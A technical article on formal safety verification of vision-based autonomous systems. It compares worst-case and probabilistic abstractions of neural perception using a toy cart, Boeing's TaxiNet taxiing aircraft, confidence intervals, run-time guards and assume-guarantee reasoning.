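# Probabilistic and worst-case abstractions of learned components in safety verification

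## The closed loop, its abstraction and two kinds of guarantee

Safety verification uses proof or exhaustive computation to establish, before a machine enters service, that it will stay out of dangerous states. Mature methods exist for classical control systems, whose parts engineers can write down as equations or state machines. A machine that steers by camera is harder to verify, because a neural network turns each image into an estimate of the machine's position, and nobody can write down what the network will do with every possible image. Engineers usually replace the network, the camera and the surroundings with a simpler model, called an abstraction, and verify the machine with that model. Some abstractions list the errors the network could make, while others give each error a probability. The choice determines what a successful proof establishes about the machine and what evidence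 is needed to support it.

### The loop

A camera-guided machine repeats one cycle. At step t it is in a state s_t, for example its distance from the centre of a lane and its heading. The environment condition e_t stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as light, weather and road surface. The camera c turns the two into an image x_t, the network h (the perception module) turns the image into an estimate ŝ_t, the controller g chooses an action a_t, and the dynamics f produce the next state:

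x_t = c(s_t, e_t),  ŝ_t = h(x_t),  a_t = g(ŝ_t),  s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

The whole loop is s_{t+1} = f(s_t, g(h(c(s_t, e_t)))), and a run is the resulting sequence of states. The loop is closed, so a wrong estimate changes the action, which changes the state and so the next image. A verifier therefore has to follow errors through time, and counting the images that produce wrong estimates is not enough to determine whether the machine is safe. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) and most other work on the subject use the same decomposition, apart from the letters.

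### Why the camera and the network are the hard part

Engineers can model g and f with established techniques, but h and c are harder, first because there is no formal definition of a correct answer. Developers train a network on labelled examples, without a written requirement from which a proof could start. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of a pedestrian, which one can define as an arrangement of legs, torso, arms and head, but none of those has a definition over pixels either. *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that most of the properties one would want from a perception system also lack a formal definition. Tools can check narrower properties of a network on its own, for instance that its output stays the same when the pixels change very slightly, but this does not show that the original output was right.

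Stating the requirement in terms of the machine avoids this problem. A lane is hard to define in pixels, as *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic et al., 2021) points out, but "the vehicle stays within its lane" is a simple condition on s. Verifying the closed loop requires no other specification, but it does require some account of what h and c do, which is hard to obtain for large networks. Perception networks have thousands, millions or even billions of parameters, and formal tools can handle only networks of modest size, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023). Image inputs make verification harder still. A verifier usually computes a reachable set, which contains every state the machine can enter. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic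 World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) describes how pushing a set of states through a high-dimensional image adds a little slack at every layer, until the reachable set is too loose to prove anything.

No equation gives the camera's image for a given state, and one state can produce many images. An aircraft two metres left of a taxiway's centre line is in the same state at noon, at dusk and in rain, but the camera records a different image each time. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) therefore treats the camera as a map from a state to a distribution over images. The paper studies TaxiNet, a network that guides aircraft along taxiways.

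One response is to keep the network and replace only the camera with a learned image generator. The guarantee then applies to the real machine only to the extent that the generator is faithful to the real camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) state this condition at the outset of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. A more drastic response is to replace both the camera and the network with one small map from states to estimates. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues built for TaxiNet, the map's size grows with the number of possible outputs and does not depend on the number of network parameters.

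### Abstraction and soundness

A worst-case abstraction allows a set M(s) of estimates in each state s. The abstraction is sound, or conservative, if M(s) contains h(c(s, e)) for every state s and every e in the set E of environment conditions under consideration.

Soundness ensures that a safety proof about the model also holds for the machine, by induction on the steps of a run. The model and the machine start in the same state. At each step, M allows whatever estimate the real network produces, so the model has a run in which the controller receives that estimate and takes the same action, which leads to the same next state. Every run of the machine is therefore also a run of the model, so if no run of the model enters the unsafe set, no run of the machine does.

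An unsafe model does not imply an unsafe machine, because the model may contain runs that the machine could never produce, and one of those may end in a crash. A map M that allows every estimate in every state is sound for any network, but few controllers stay safe when their input may be arbitrary, so the analyst wants M as small as soundness permits. Showing that a small M is sound is as hard as the original problem. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this. They do not attempt a formal proof of soundness, and instead offer statistical evidence of how closely their abstraction matches the network.

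A probabilistic abstraction that gives a single distribution over estimates for each state describes the real network only if every probability in it is exactly right, which no finite set of images can ensure. Peper and colleagues define soundness for models that describe a set of distributions, and require that set to contain the true distribution over runs. When the set is built from data, they require only statistical soundness, which means that the procedure must produce a set containing the true distribution with at least a stated probability over the draw of the data.

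### One cart, two abstractions

A toy system, a cart following a track, illustrates the difference. The cart has two working states, centre and edge, and one unsafe state, off the track, which it can never leave. The controller drives straight when the estimate is "centre" and steers across when it is "edge". Driving straight keeps a centred cart in the centre but takes a cart at the edge off the track. Steering across returns a cart at the edge to the centre but sends a centred cart to the edge.

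| True state | Worst-case abstraction: possible estimates | Probabilistic abstraction: chance of each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| centre | centre, edge | centre 0.90, edge 0.10 |
| edge | centre, edge | centre 0.01, edge 0.99 |

The middle column gives a non-deterministic system, in which several next states are possible. The set {centre, edge} assigns no probabilities to these states, not even equal ones. A verifier follows every branch. From the centre, one wrong estimate takes the cart to the edge and a second takes it off the track, so verification fails after two steps. It would fail in the same way even if the second error occurred only once in a billion images.

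Now suppose the engineers can show that the network never reports "centre" when the cart is at the edge. The second row then contains only "edge", the reachable set becomes {centre, edge}, and the cart stays on the track for as long as it runs. This holds however often the errors in the first row occur, because a worst-case analysis depends only on which errors are possible.

The right-hand column gives a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability of each move is the sum of the probabilities of all the estimates that lead the controller to make it. A centred cart stays put with probability 0.90 and drifts to the edge with probability 0.10; a cart at the edge returns to the centre with probability 0.99 and leaves the track with probability 0.01. Starting from the centre, the chance of leaving the track within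 two steps is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Within three steps, the cart could also spend an extra step in the centre before leaving, which adds 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0009, for a total of 0.0019. The chance rises to 0.8 per cent within 10 steps, 8.6 per cent within 100 and 60 per cent within 1,000, so a failure probability is meaningful only if the number of steps is stated. The arithmetic is simple because the cart cannot return once it leaves the track, so the chance of being off after N steps equals the chance of having left at any time up to then. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, make their error state impossible to leave for this reason.

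### Two claims

Let U be the unsafe set and S₀ the set of starting states. The worst-case claim, "no run reaches an unsafe state", is:

for every s₀ in S₀ and every sequence e₀, e₁, … in E, and for every t, s_t is not in U.

The probabilistic claim, "the probability of reaching an unsafe state within N steps is at most p", is:

for every s₀ in S₀, Pr(s_t is in U for some t ≤ N) ≤ p, where D is the distribution from which the conditions e₀, e₁, … come.

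The first claim ranges over runs one at a time, and a single bad run refutes it. It depends on the set E and not on how often each condition in E arises. The second claim concerns the total weight of the bad runs under D. One bad run does not refute it, and neither do a thousand, if together they carry little enough weight. Change D without changing E, for instance by driving more often at dusk, and the first claim stands while the second may fall. (Many worst-case proofs also stop at a finite horizon, and then "for every t" becomes "for every t ≤ N".)

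Papers do not always make clear whether their guarantees are worst-case or probabilistic. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and found that researchers often encode uncertainty as a fixed bound. The reader then cannot tell whether values outside the bound are impossible or merely improbable. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop of verification and machine learning researchers, describes worst-case guarantees as strong but hard to obtain, because the methods scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they do not rule out rare events and they rely on an input distribution that may not hold in practice. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled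 Autonomous Systems*, applies both kinds to TaxiNet and labels the probabilistic one "average-case", which makes its limited scope clear.

A model can also mix the two. Suppose the cart's network misreports the edge with probability 0.01 by day and 0.05 at dusk, and the engineers don't know how often the cart will run at dusk. They can model the light as a non-deterministic choice and keep the errors probabilistic, which gives a Markov decision process. A verifier then looks for the worst sequence of choices, which here is dusk at every step, and the chance of leaving the track within 100 steps rises from 8.6 to 36 per cent. The analyst has to report 36 per cent. Assuming that dusk covers half of all steps would give a lower figure, but somebody would have to defend that assumption.

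### Failure probability, confidence and assumptions

So far we have taken the numbers in the table as given. In practice, engineers estimate them from labelled images, which introduces a second kind of uncertainty.

Suppose the engineers photograph the track 200 times with the cart at the edge, and the network outputs "centre" twice. The estimated error rate is 0.01, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Peper and colleagues also use) runs from about 0.0012 to 0.036. With the first row of the table known exactly, the chance of leaving the track within 100 steps could still lie anywhere between about 1 and 28 per cent, with a point estimate of 8.6 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, not the chance that the cart stays on the track. If the engineers repeatedly collected 200 new images and computed an interval each time, at least 95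 per cent of those intervals would contain the true error rate. More images would narrow the interval without changing the cart's actual chance of leaving the track.

A common special case is a network that makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were q, the probability of this would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, which is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. If the network makes no errors on 300 images, the bound is about 1 per cent. A bound of one in a million requires about three million images without an error. The rule is familiar from drug trials, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a drug does not cause the harm in question.

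A finite sample can bound how often an error occurs, but it cannot by itself show that the error is impossible. Under the rule, it would therefore be a mistake to enter "edge" as the only possible estimate at the edge of the track just because 300 images there produced no errors. An engineer could use that entry to prove that the cart never leaves the track, yet the same 300 images are compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent, and so with an 8.6 per cent chance of leaving within 100 steps. The same difficulty arises when the estimate is a number and M(s) is a band around the true value. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) observes that worst-case bounds of this sort may need strong assumptions, and instead uses conformal prediction, which gives a band that holds with a stated probability.

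Real models contain many estimated numbers, and the intervals for all of them have to be right together. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. With 20 intervals at 95 per cent confidence each, the bound on the chance that some interval is wrong is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which gives no assurance. Building each interval at 99.75 per cent confidence gives at least 95 per cent confidence in all 20, since 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. The bound also applies over time, so if the chance of failure is at most 0.0001 in each step, the chance of any failure in 1,000 steps is at most 0.1.

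Peper and colleagues use the union bound when they build their intervals. In their example of a simulated car on a hill, the network's error falls into one of 11 bins, and the algorithm as printed divides the permitted chance of a wrong interval by 11. That covers the bins belonging to one state. The model has 1,008 states, and using the same bound to get joint confidence in all of them would require dividing by a further 1,008, which would widen the intervals and weaken the safety figure.

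Neither the failure probability nor the confidence level accounts for whether the modelling assumptions are true. Li and colleagues state that a guarantee proved about a model applies to the real system if the assumptions connecting the two are true. If they are false, the proof is still valid but implies nothing about the real system. In their survey, assumptions about modelling made up 53.8 per cent of the labels they assigned, and assumptions about sensing and perception only 8.5 per cent, although safety was the most common guarantee.

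For the probabilistic abstraction of TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues state two such assumptions: the test images are independent draws from the conditions of operation, and those conditions do not change over time. A Markov chain also makes an assumption about how errors follow one another, which is easier to overlook. Peper and colleagues let the environment condition vary at random from step to step, whereas Hsieh and colleagues hold it fixed for a whole run. In the cart example, the 1 per cent error rate at the edge might come entirely from one day in a hundred, when glare makes the network wrong at the edge every time. The chance of leaving the track within 1,000 steps would then be about 1 per cent, not the 60 per cent that the chain gave. Assuming independent errors can also understate the risk. If an accident took two consecutive errors, a given pair would occur once in 10,000 times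 with independent errors, but once in 100 with the glare. A worst-case abstraction does not depend on how errors follow one another, because a set that allows the error at any step also allows it at every step.

Peper and colleagues try to put a number on the third quantity too. They write β for the bound on the probability of failure, α for the chance that the data produced a false model, and γ for the probability, given data from a new environment, that the model does not fit that environment. In a simulation of an agent heading for a waypoint, with α at 0.05, the verified chance of success from the far corner was at least 0.69. In a separate test, fresh data from the original environment gave a probability of fit between 0.65 and 0.78. When the researchers biased the agent's estimates of the waypoint's position by 2.45 units or more, the probability of fit fell to zero, and the share of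 successful runs dropped from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent or lower.

The three numbers do not combine into a single probability of an accident, because β refers to repeated runs, α refers to repeated collections of data, and γ is a degree of belief that starts from a prior. The reported fit is also a median over the model's states, so the model may fit up to half of them less well, possibly including the states from which the agent crashes.

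## A taxiing aircraft with perception modelled as error probabilities

TaxiNet is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Boeing built it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A camera on the aircraft takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels, and a 24-layer neural network computes the cross-track error and the heading error from it. The cross-track error is the distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and that line. The controller uses both errors to steer.

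Boeing supplied two safety requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it is off the taxiway. Its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line, because a sharper angle would be hard to correct. In their 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft breaks each requirement. On 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, the network's average error was 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. These averages are well inside the limits, but they are not enough to determine whether the closed loop is safe.

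### From test images to a Markov chain

The researchers first divided position into five classes (centre, near left, far left, near right and far right) and heading into three (straight, left and right), which gives 15 working states. Each quantity also has an error value that marks a broken requirement. The researchers sorted the network's numerical outputs into the same classes so they could treat the network as a classifier. Its outputs always lie within the limits, so they never indicate a violation, although the aircraft can still break a requirement.

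They then ran the network on all the images and counted how often each true class led to each reported class. For heading, the confusion matrix is as follows, with the share of each row in brackets:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
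| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

If C[s, ŝ] is the number of images with true class s and reported class ŝ, the abstraction assigns that report the probability

α(s, ŝ) = C[s, ŝ] / (total of row s).

A second matrix does the same for position. Of the 4,084 images taken on the centre line, the network placed 3,440 at the centre, 40 at near left and 604 at near right, which are fractions of 0.842, 0.010 and 0.148. Overall, it chose the right position class for 62 per cent of the images and the right heading class for 70 per cent.

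Because each row's counts are divided by that row's total, the probabilities do not depend on how many images show each state. A test set with few off-centre images makes the off-centre rows less precise but does not bias them. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out the related advantage that a new controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state but not the probabilities within each row.

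The remaining parts of the loop are simple rules. The controller chooses among three actions:

| Reported position | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | go straight | turn right | turn left |
| near or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| near or far right | turn left | go straight | turn left |

In the motion model, turning from a straight heading moves the aircraft one class sideways and leaves it pointing that way. Turning back restores the straight heading. If the aircraft is pointing to one side, going straight moves it one class further out, and turning further to that side breaks the heading requirement.

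The researchers modelled perception, controller and motion together as a Markov chain in the language of PRISM. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of an event from all the reachable states of a model instead of simulating sample runs. For the position requirement, the query P=?[F (cte = −1)] asks for the probability that the cross-track error, cte, eventually (F) takes its error value, −1. A constant N limits the length of the run. The published model counts from 1, so a run has at most N − 1 moves. Short runs are enough for this system because a separate planner sets waypoints along the taxiway and TaxiNet only steers from one to the next.

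### The first moves by hand

The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The model draws the two reports separately, so the probability of a pair of reports is the product of their probabilities. Adding up the pairs that lead to each action gives:

- go straight: 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.6136
- turn right: 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.2658
- turn left: 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × (0.675 + 0.021) = 0.1207

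The correct action is to go straight, so the aircraft makes an unnecessary turn nearly four times in ten. One turn breaks neither requirement. After a right turn the aircraft is near right and heading right, and a second right turn would break the heading requirement. For an aircraft at near right, the position matrix gives 0.339 for a report of "centre", 0.001 for "near left", 0.658 for "near right" and 0.002 for "far right". The controller therefore turns right again with probability

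0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368.

After a left turn, the corresponding mistake requires reports of "near right" and "straight" from an aircraft that is near left and heading left, which has probability 0.001 × 0.043, or about 0.00004. An aircraft that went straight at first cannot break the heading requirement at the second decision. The total is

0.2658 × 0.0368 + 0.1207 × 0.00004 = 0.0098.

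Almost all of this comes from the right-hand side. The network recognises a left heading 96 per cent of the time and a right heading only 52 per cent of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain the difference.

The aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway, one to turn outwards and two to go straight ahead. The probability of leaving in three moves is 0.2658 × 0.1989 × 0.1718 = 0.0091 on the right and about 0.00006 on the left. By the third move the chance of a heading violation has risen to 0.0171, so the modelled chance of breaking either requirement within three moves is 2.6 per cent.

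That figure would be alarming for a real aircraft, but it depends on the coarse model of motion as well as on the network. A single turn moves the modelled aircraft from the middle class to the next one in both position and heading, and nobody has bounded how far these jumps differ from a real aircraft's path. Scarbro and Mangal, who reuse the same 15 states plus a failure state, say that a continuous system needs a separate abstraction step with its own error bound, which they omit. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage, and it used the confusion matrices to guide the retraining of the network.

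### A guard extracted from the network

Some of the network's errors can be predicted from its internal values. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues had analysed the TaxiNet network on its own, using a tool called Prophecy to extract rules that separate its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned rules of this kind into a run-time guard. They recorded neuron values in the network's last three hidden layers on a separate set of 5,554 images, and trained decision trees to predict when an estimate would be wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules, which has eight conditions on neuron values, matched 755 of the images, and the network's error exceeded one of those limits on all of them.

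In operation, the system discards any image that matches a selected rule and takes another. After ten consecutive discards, it aborts and hands over to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) pass the guard. Accuracy on these is 66 per cent for position and 76 per cent for heading, and the probability that the network classifies a right heading as left falls from 0.107 to 0.048. Repeating the calculation above with the new matrices gives a probability of 0.0043 for a heading violation at the second decision, down from 0.0098. PRISM also gave a lower probability of violating each requirement with the guard in place.

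The guard may stop the aircraft, which happens after ten discards in a row. In the model, the chance of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million at each decision, assuming that every new picture is an independent draw. But two pictures taken moments apart show the same stretch of taxiway in the same light, so if the first matches a rule, the second often will too, and aborts could be far more common than this figure implies. The model also uses one pass rate for all states, although in the published counts 95 per cent of the images with a left heading pass, but only 79 per cent of those with a straight heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise.

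### Confidence intervals and zero counts

The calculation so far treats every entry in the matrices as exact. To allow for sampling error, the researchers used a second tool, FACT, which takes the counts themselves as input. It first derives a formula for the probability of failure with the transition probabilities as unknowns. It then computes confidence intervals for all the unknowns jointly and searches for the smallest and largest values the formula can take within those intervals.

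Computing confidence intervals is much slower than computing a single figure. With the guarded model, PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop for a horizon of 30, whereas FACT could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours. A horizon of 4 allows three moves, the fewest in which the aircraft can leave the taxiway. The confidence intervals therefore cover only the first possible excursion, and PRISM's figures for longer runs have no intervals.

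To run the interval analysis even at a horizon of 4, the researchers removed the transition for any error that never occurred in the images, which treats that error as impossible. In the heading matrix, for instance, the network never reported "right" in 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left. By the 3/n rule, those images are compatible with an error rate of up to 3/2,101, or about 0.14 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal keep such transitions and give them the upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval. When no errors occur in n images, this is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 0.18 per cent for 2,101 images.

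Entering 0.14 per cent in the hand calculation makes the mistaken second left turn about 20 times more likely, but the total only rises from 0.00977 to 0.00988, because most of it comes from the right-hand side. Similarly, when Păsăreanu and colleagues ran FACT with and without the unobserved transitions, for the heading requirement and a horizon of 3, the intervals differed very little. Including the transitions increased the run time from 6 seconds to 141, and FACT produced no results with them at longer horizons, for the other requirement, or with the guard.

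However, their check could not test the zero probabilities that affect whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway, because it cannot leave within a horizon of 3. Only 398 images show the aircraft at far left, and the network did not place it on the right in any of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues cite the absence of such "blatant" errors as a good sign and suggest that a formal proof could rule them out, but they do not have one. Without a proof, the error rate could be as high as 0.75 per cent, given no errors in 398 images. If the aircraft were at far left and heading straight, this error would usually make the controller turn left, off the taxiway. Including the error at that rate raises the chance of such a turn from 0.8 to 1.3 per cent. If Boeing retrains the network and removes its common errors, these unobserved ones will make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

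### Independent errors and representative images

To keep the model small, Păsăreanu and colleagues drew the position and heading reports independently. Both come from the same picture, so a shadow or a faded line could easily spoil both. The published matrices do not show how often this happens, but they do limit its effect. In the dangerous case of an aircraft near right and heading right, a second right turn almost always requires the reports "centre" and "left", which have separate probabilities of 0.339 and 0.107. If the two errors never coincided, a second right turn would be nearly impossible. If every report of "left" came with a report of "centre", the probability of that turn would be about 0.108 instead of 0.037. With the first decision unchanged, the chance of a heading violation at the second decision could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 0.029.

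The researchers acknowledge that one matrix for position and heading together would be more precise. It would have 15 rows instead of eight, with 15 possible reports in each row, so many more cells would have low or zero counts with the same images.

Errors may also be correlated from one step to the next, like those caused by glare in the cart example. In the most common route to a heading violation, the network first reports a straight heading as left (probability 0.304) and then reports a right heading as left (0.107). If the errors are independent, both occur with probability 0.033. If one lighting condition caused both and lasted for the whole run, that probability could be 0.107.

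There is evidence that TaxiNet's failures depend on conditions in this way. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched a simulator for environment conditions in which the aircraft broke its specification. They found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centre line or left the runway, traced these failures to distinct causes, and eliminated several by retraining the network. Such a search gives no guarantee when it finds no failures, but this one shows that the probability of failure in a particular run can be far from the average over all images, which the confusion matrix supplies.

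In a 2023 talk, Pasareanu responded to several doubts about whether the test images represent operating conditions. For rare events, Pasareanu proposed "smarter" sampling, such as stratified sampling, in which engineers deliberately collect more images of uncommon cases. This works well for uncommon states, such as far left, because each state's row has its own total. It is harder for uncommon weather, because sunny and foggy images of the same state share a row. Someone has to weight them by how often fog occurs, using a figure from outside the test set.

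Pasareanu suggested further run-time guards for inputs unlike the training data and for images altered by an adversary. The reply on unrepresentative data was that the analysis describes an average case, and that "the system should be safe at least in this average case". This is a reasonable minimum requirement, because a design that fails it needs more work. But if the test images are unrepresentative, a good average result over them is little evidence of safety at the airport where the aircraft will taxi. Another suggestion was to leave the perception probabilities as unknowns and use the analysis to find which values would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers could then compare those values with new data from each airport.

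Other responses change the abstraction. Watson and colleagues estimate a separate table of error probabilities for each environment condition. A companion study by Păsăreanu and colleagues drops the probabilities and assumes the network may produce any output.

### Choosing a controller from the same tables

The TaxiNet analysis takes the controller as given, but it builds on DeepDECS, an earlier method that uses confusion matrices to choose the controller. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates DeepDECS with a mobile robot that may meet another moving agent between waypoints. A network uses the agent's relative position, speed and direction to predict whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait or proceed.

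DeepDECS also runs checks on the network, but it keeps the outputs that fail them. It groups the test data by the check results and computes a confusion matrix for each group, so that the controller can rely on some outputs more than others. One check tests whether the network's calibrated confidence is at least 0.8. When the robot was not on a collision course, the network was right for 95 per cent of the inputs that passed and 50 per cent of those that failed. The controller's free parameters are the probabilities of waiting after each combination of prediction and check result. For the robot, the researchers varied each parameter in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM to analyse every combination of values. They discarded combinations with less than a 0.9 probability of a collision-free journey and kept those with the best trade-offs between safety and journey time.

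Using the checks gave better trade-offs than using the network's output alone, although a second check added much less than the first. The researchers also proved that an extra check can never make the best available controller worse, because the synthesis can ignore its result. For comparison, they designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. These controllers did not perform as predicted. In a second application, which issues alerts to inattentive drivers of partly automated cars, none of the controllers designed this way met the required limits on risk and nuisance, even in predicted performance.

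Scarbro and Mangal use the TaxiNet confusion data in a shield that blocks unsafe actions while the aircraft is moving. With a shield that tracked the aircraft's probable state using the point estimates, 35.5 per cent of 200 simulated runs failed within 20 steps, and another 15.5 per cent stopped because the shield had no action left to allow. With intervals instead, failures fell to 25.5 per cent and stops rose to 21.5 per cent. An older type of shield, which records which reports are possible in each state but not how often they occur, stopped almost every run at the start. TaxiNet confuses so many states that no action was safe in all the states consistent with a report.

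All these methods assume that the test data match the operating conditions. Calinescu and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the operating conditions they assumed. They give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer and used in winter, when snow has changed the landscape. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to changing environments by using new error measurements from an updated network to synthesise a new controller during operation.

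## The same aircraft with perception that may report anything

The failure probabilities for TaxiNet hold only if Boeing's images represent the conditions in which the aircraft taxis. In a companion study, also from 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues dropped that assumption and allowed the network to report any position and heading at any moment, whatever the camera records. This covers fog, an unfamiliar airport and an attacker who tampers with the images. The aircraft is not safe if it steers by arbitrary reports, so the researchers computed which sequences of reports would keep it safe. They did this using only the controller and the motion model, without analysing the network.

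### Two wrong reports are enough

The study's coarsest model has three position classes (left, centre and right, each a little over 5 metres wide) and the same three headings, giving nine states and nine possible reports. The controller follows the same steering rules, with the near and far classes merged. The researchers first checked the model with perfect perception, where every report matches the true state, and found no errors. Any failure in the model therefore comes from wrong reports.

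If the network may report anything, the aircraft can fail in two decisions. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. If the network reports "centre, heading left" twice, the controller turns right twice, and the aircraft breaks the heading requirement. In the Markov chain, this path had a probability of just under 1 per cent. A worst-case verifier ignores how likely the path is and finds the system unsafe. Narrower position classes do not change the result, because two right turns in a row break the heading requirement on any grid.

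The result is the same if the analysis allows only the errors that appear in the data. In the confusion matrices from the probabilistic study by Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network misreported some straight and right headings as left, and it placed the aircraft at the centre in 1,119 images taken at near right. A worst-case abstraction built from these tables still allows both errors, and the two right turns still follow. The abstraction is also no longer sound, because an error missing from the images may be rare rather than impossible.

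Because the analysis doesn't use probabilities, its result also stays the same when an error becomes rarer but remains possible. If retraining cut the number of right headings misreported as left from 211 to one, the probability of this path in the Markov chain would fall by about 99.5 per cent, but the worst-case result would not change.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning divides a system into parts and proves something about each part separately. In the TaxiNet study, M₁ is the controller together with the motion model, M₂ is the camera together with the network, and P stands for Boeing's two safety requirements. The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies the assumption A also satisfies P. The basic proof rule is:

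if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

The word "true" marks a claim that needs no assumption, and ∥ joins two components that run together. In words, if the aircraft is safe whenever perception satisfies A, and perception always satisfies A, then the whole system is safe.

The rule does not supply A, which developers used to write by hand, adding restrictions until the unrealistic failures disappeared. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer automated this step in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002). In their example, a program shares a variable with other software and takes a lock before each access. The program fails when checked against software that may do anything. Their algorithm returns the condition under which the program is safe, which is that the other software must take the lock too.

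### Computing the weakest assumption

The algorithm works on a labelled transition system, which is a graph whose arrows carry the names of events. For TaxiNet, the relevant events are the network's reports and the changes in the aircraft's true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues adapted the 2002 algorithm, which has five steps:

1. Compose the system with the error state. The algorithm combines M₁ with an automaton that enters an error state as soon as a requirement fails. It then hides the events that do not pass between M₁ and perception, such as steering commands.
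2. Propagate the error backwards. If perception cannot prevent the event that leads to the error state, the state before that event becomes an error state too, and the step repeats. After the second right turn, no later report can help, so the error moves back to the report that caused the turn. If it moves all the way back to the starting state, no network could make the system safe.
3. Determinise the graph. The same sequence of visible events may lead to several different states. The algorithm merges these into one set and treats the set as an error if any of its members is one, so a sequence that might end in failure counts as a failure.
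4. Complete the graph. M₁ never produces some sequences, and the algorithm sends these to an extra state that imposes no restrictions.
5. Remove the error state and every arrow into it. The remaining graph is the assumption.

The 2002 version propagated errors only over hidden events. For TaxiNet, the researchers also propagated them over changes in the true state, which perception can observe but not prevent.

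The result is the weakest assumption, meaning the whole system is safe if and only if perception satisfies it. A perception contract that bounds the size of the error is sufficient for safety but usually not necessary, so the system may still be safe with a network that breaks the contract.

### What the network has to get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues also extracted local requirements from the assumption. These requirements specify which reports are acceptable for each true state. On the coarsest grid, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine states. The last column of the table uses the error rates in the study's appendix, with position and heading drawn independently.

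| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable reports (of 9) | Chance of an unacceptable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | any | 9 | 0 |
| centre, heading left | straight, right | 6 | 0.2% |
| centre, heading right | straight, left | 6 | 10.4% |
| left, straight | straight, right | 6 | 1.4% |
| right, straight | straight, left | 6 | 12.1% |
| left, heading left | right | 3 | 2.9% |
| right, heading right | left | 3 | 25.7% |

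The requirement in the last row applies when the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right. The network must then report "right, heading right", "centre, heading right" or "right, heading straight". Only the first report is correct, but the other two are harmless because all three make the controller turn left. With the appendix's error rates, the network reports both position and heading correctly in 31 per cent of these cases, but gives an acceptable report in 74 per cent.

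Developers could therefore test or train a network against a looser target than full accuracy. The researchers left such training for future work, but Boeing was already using the requirements to help specify what the network must do.

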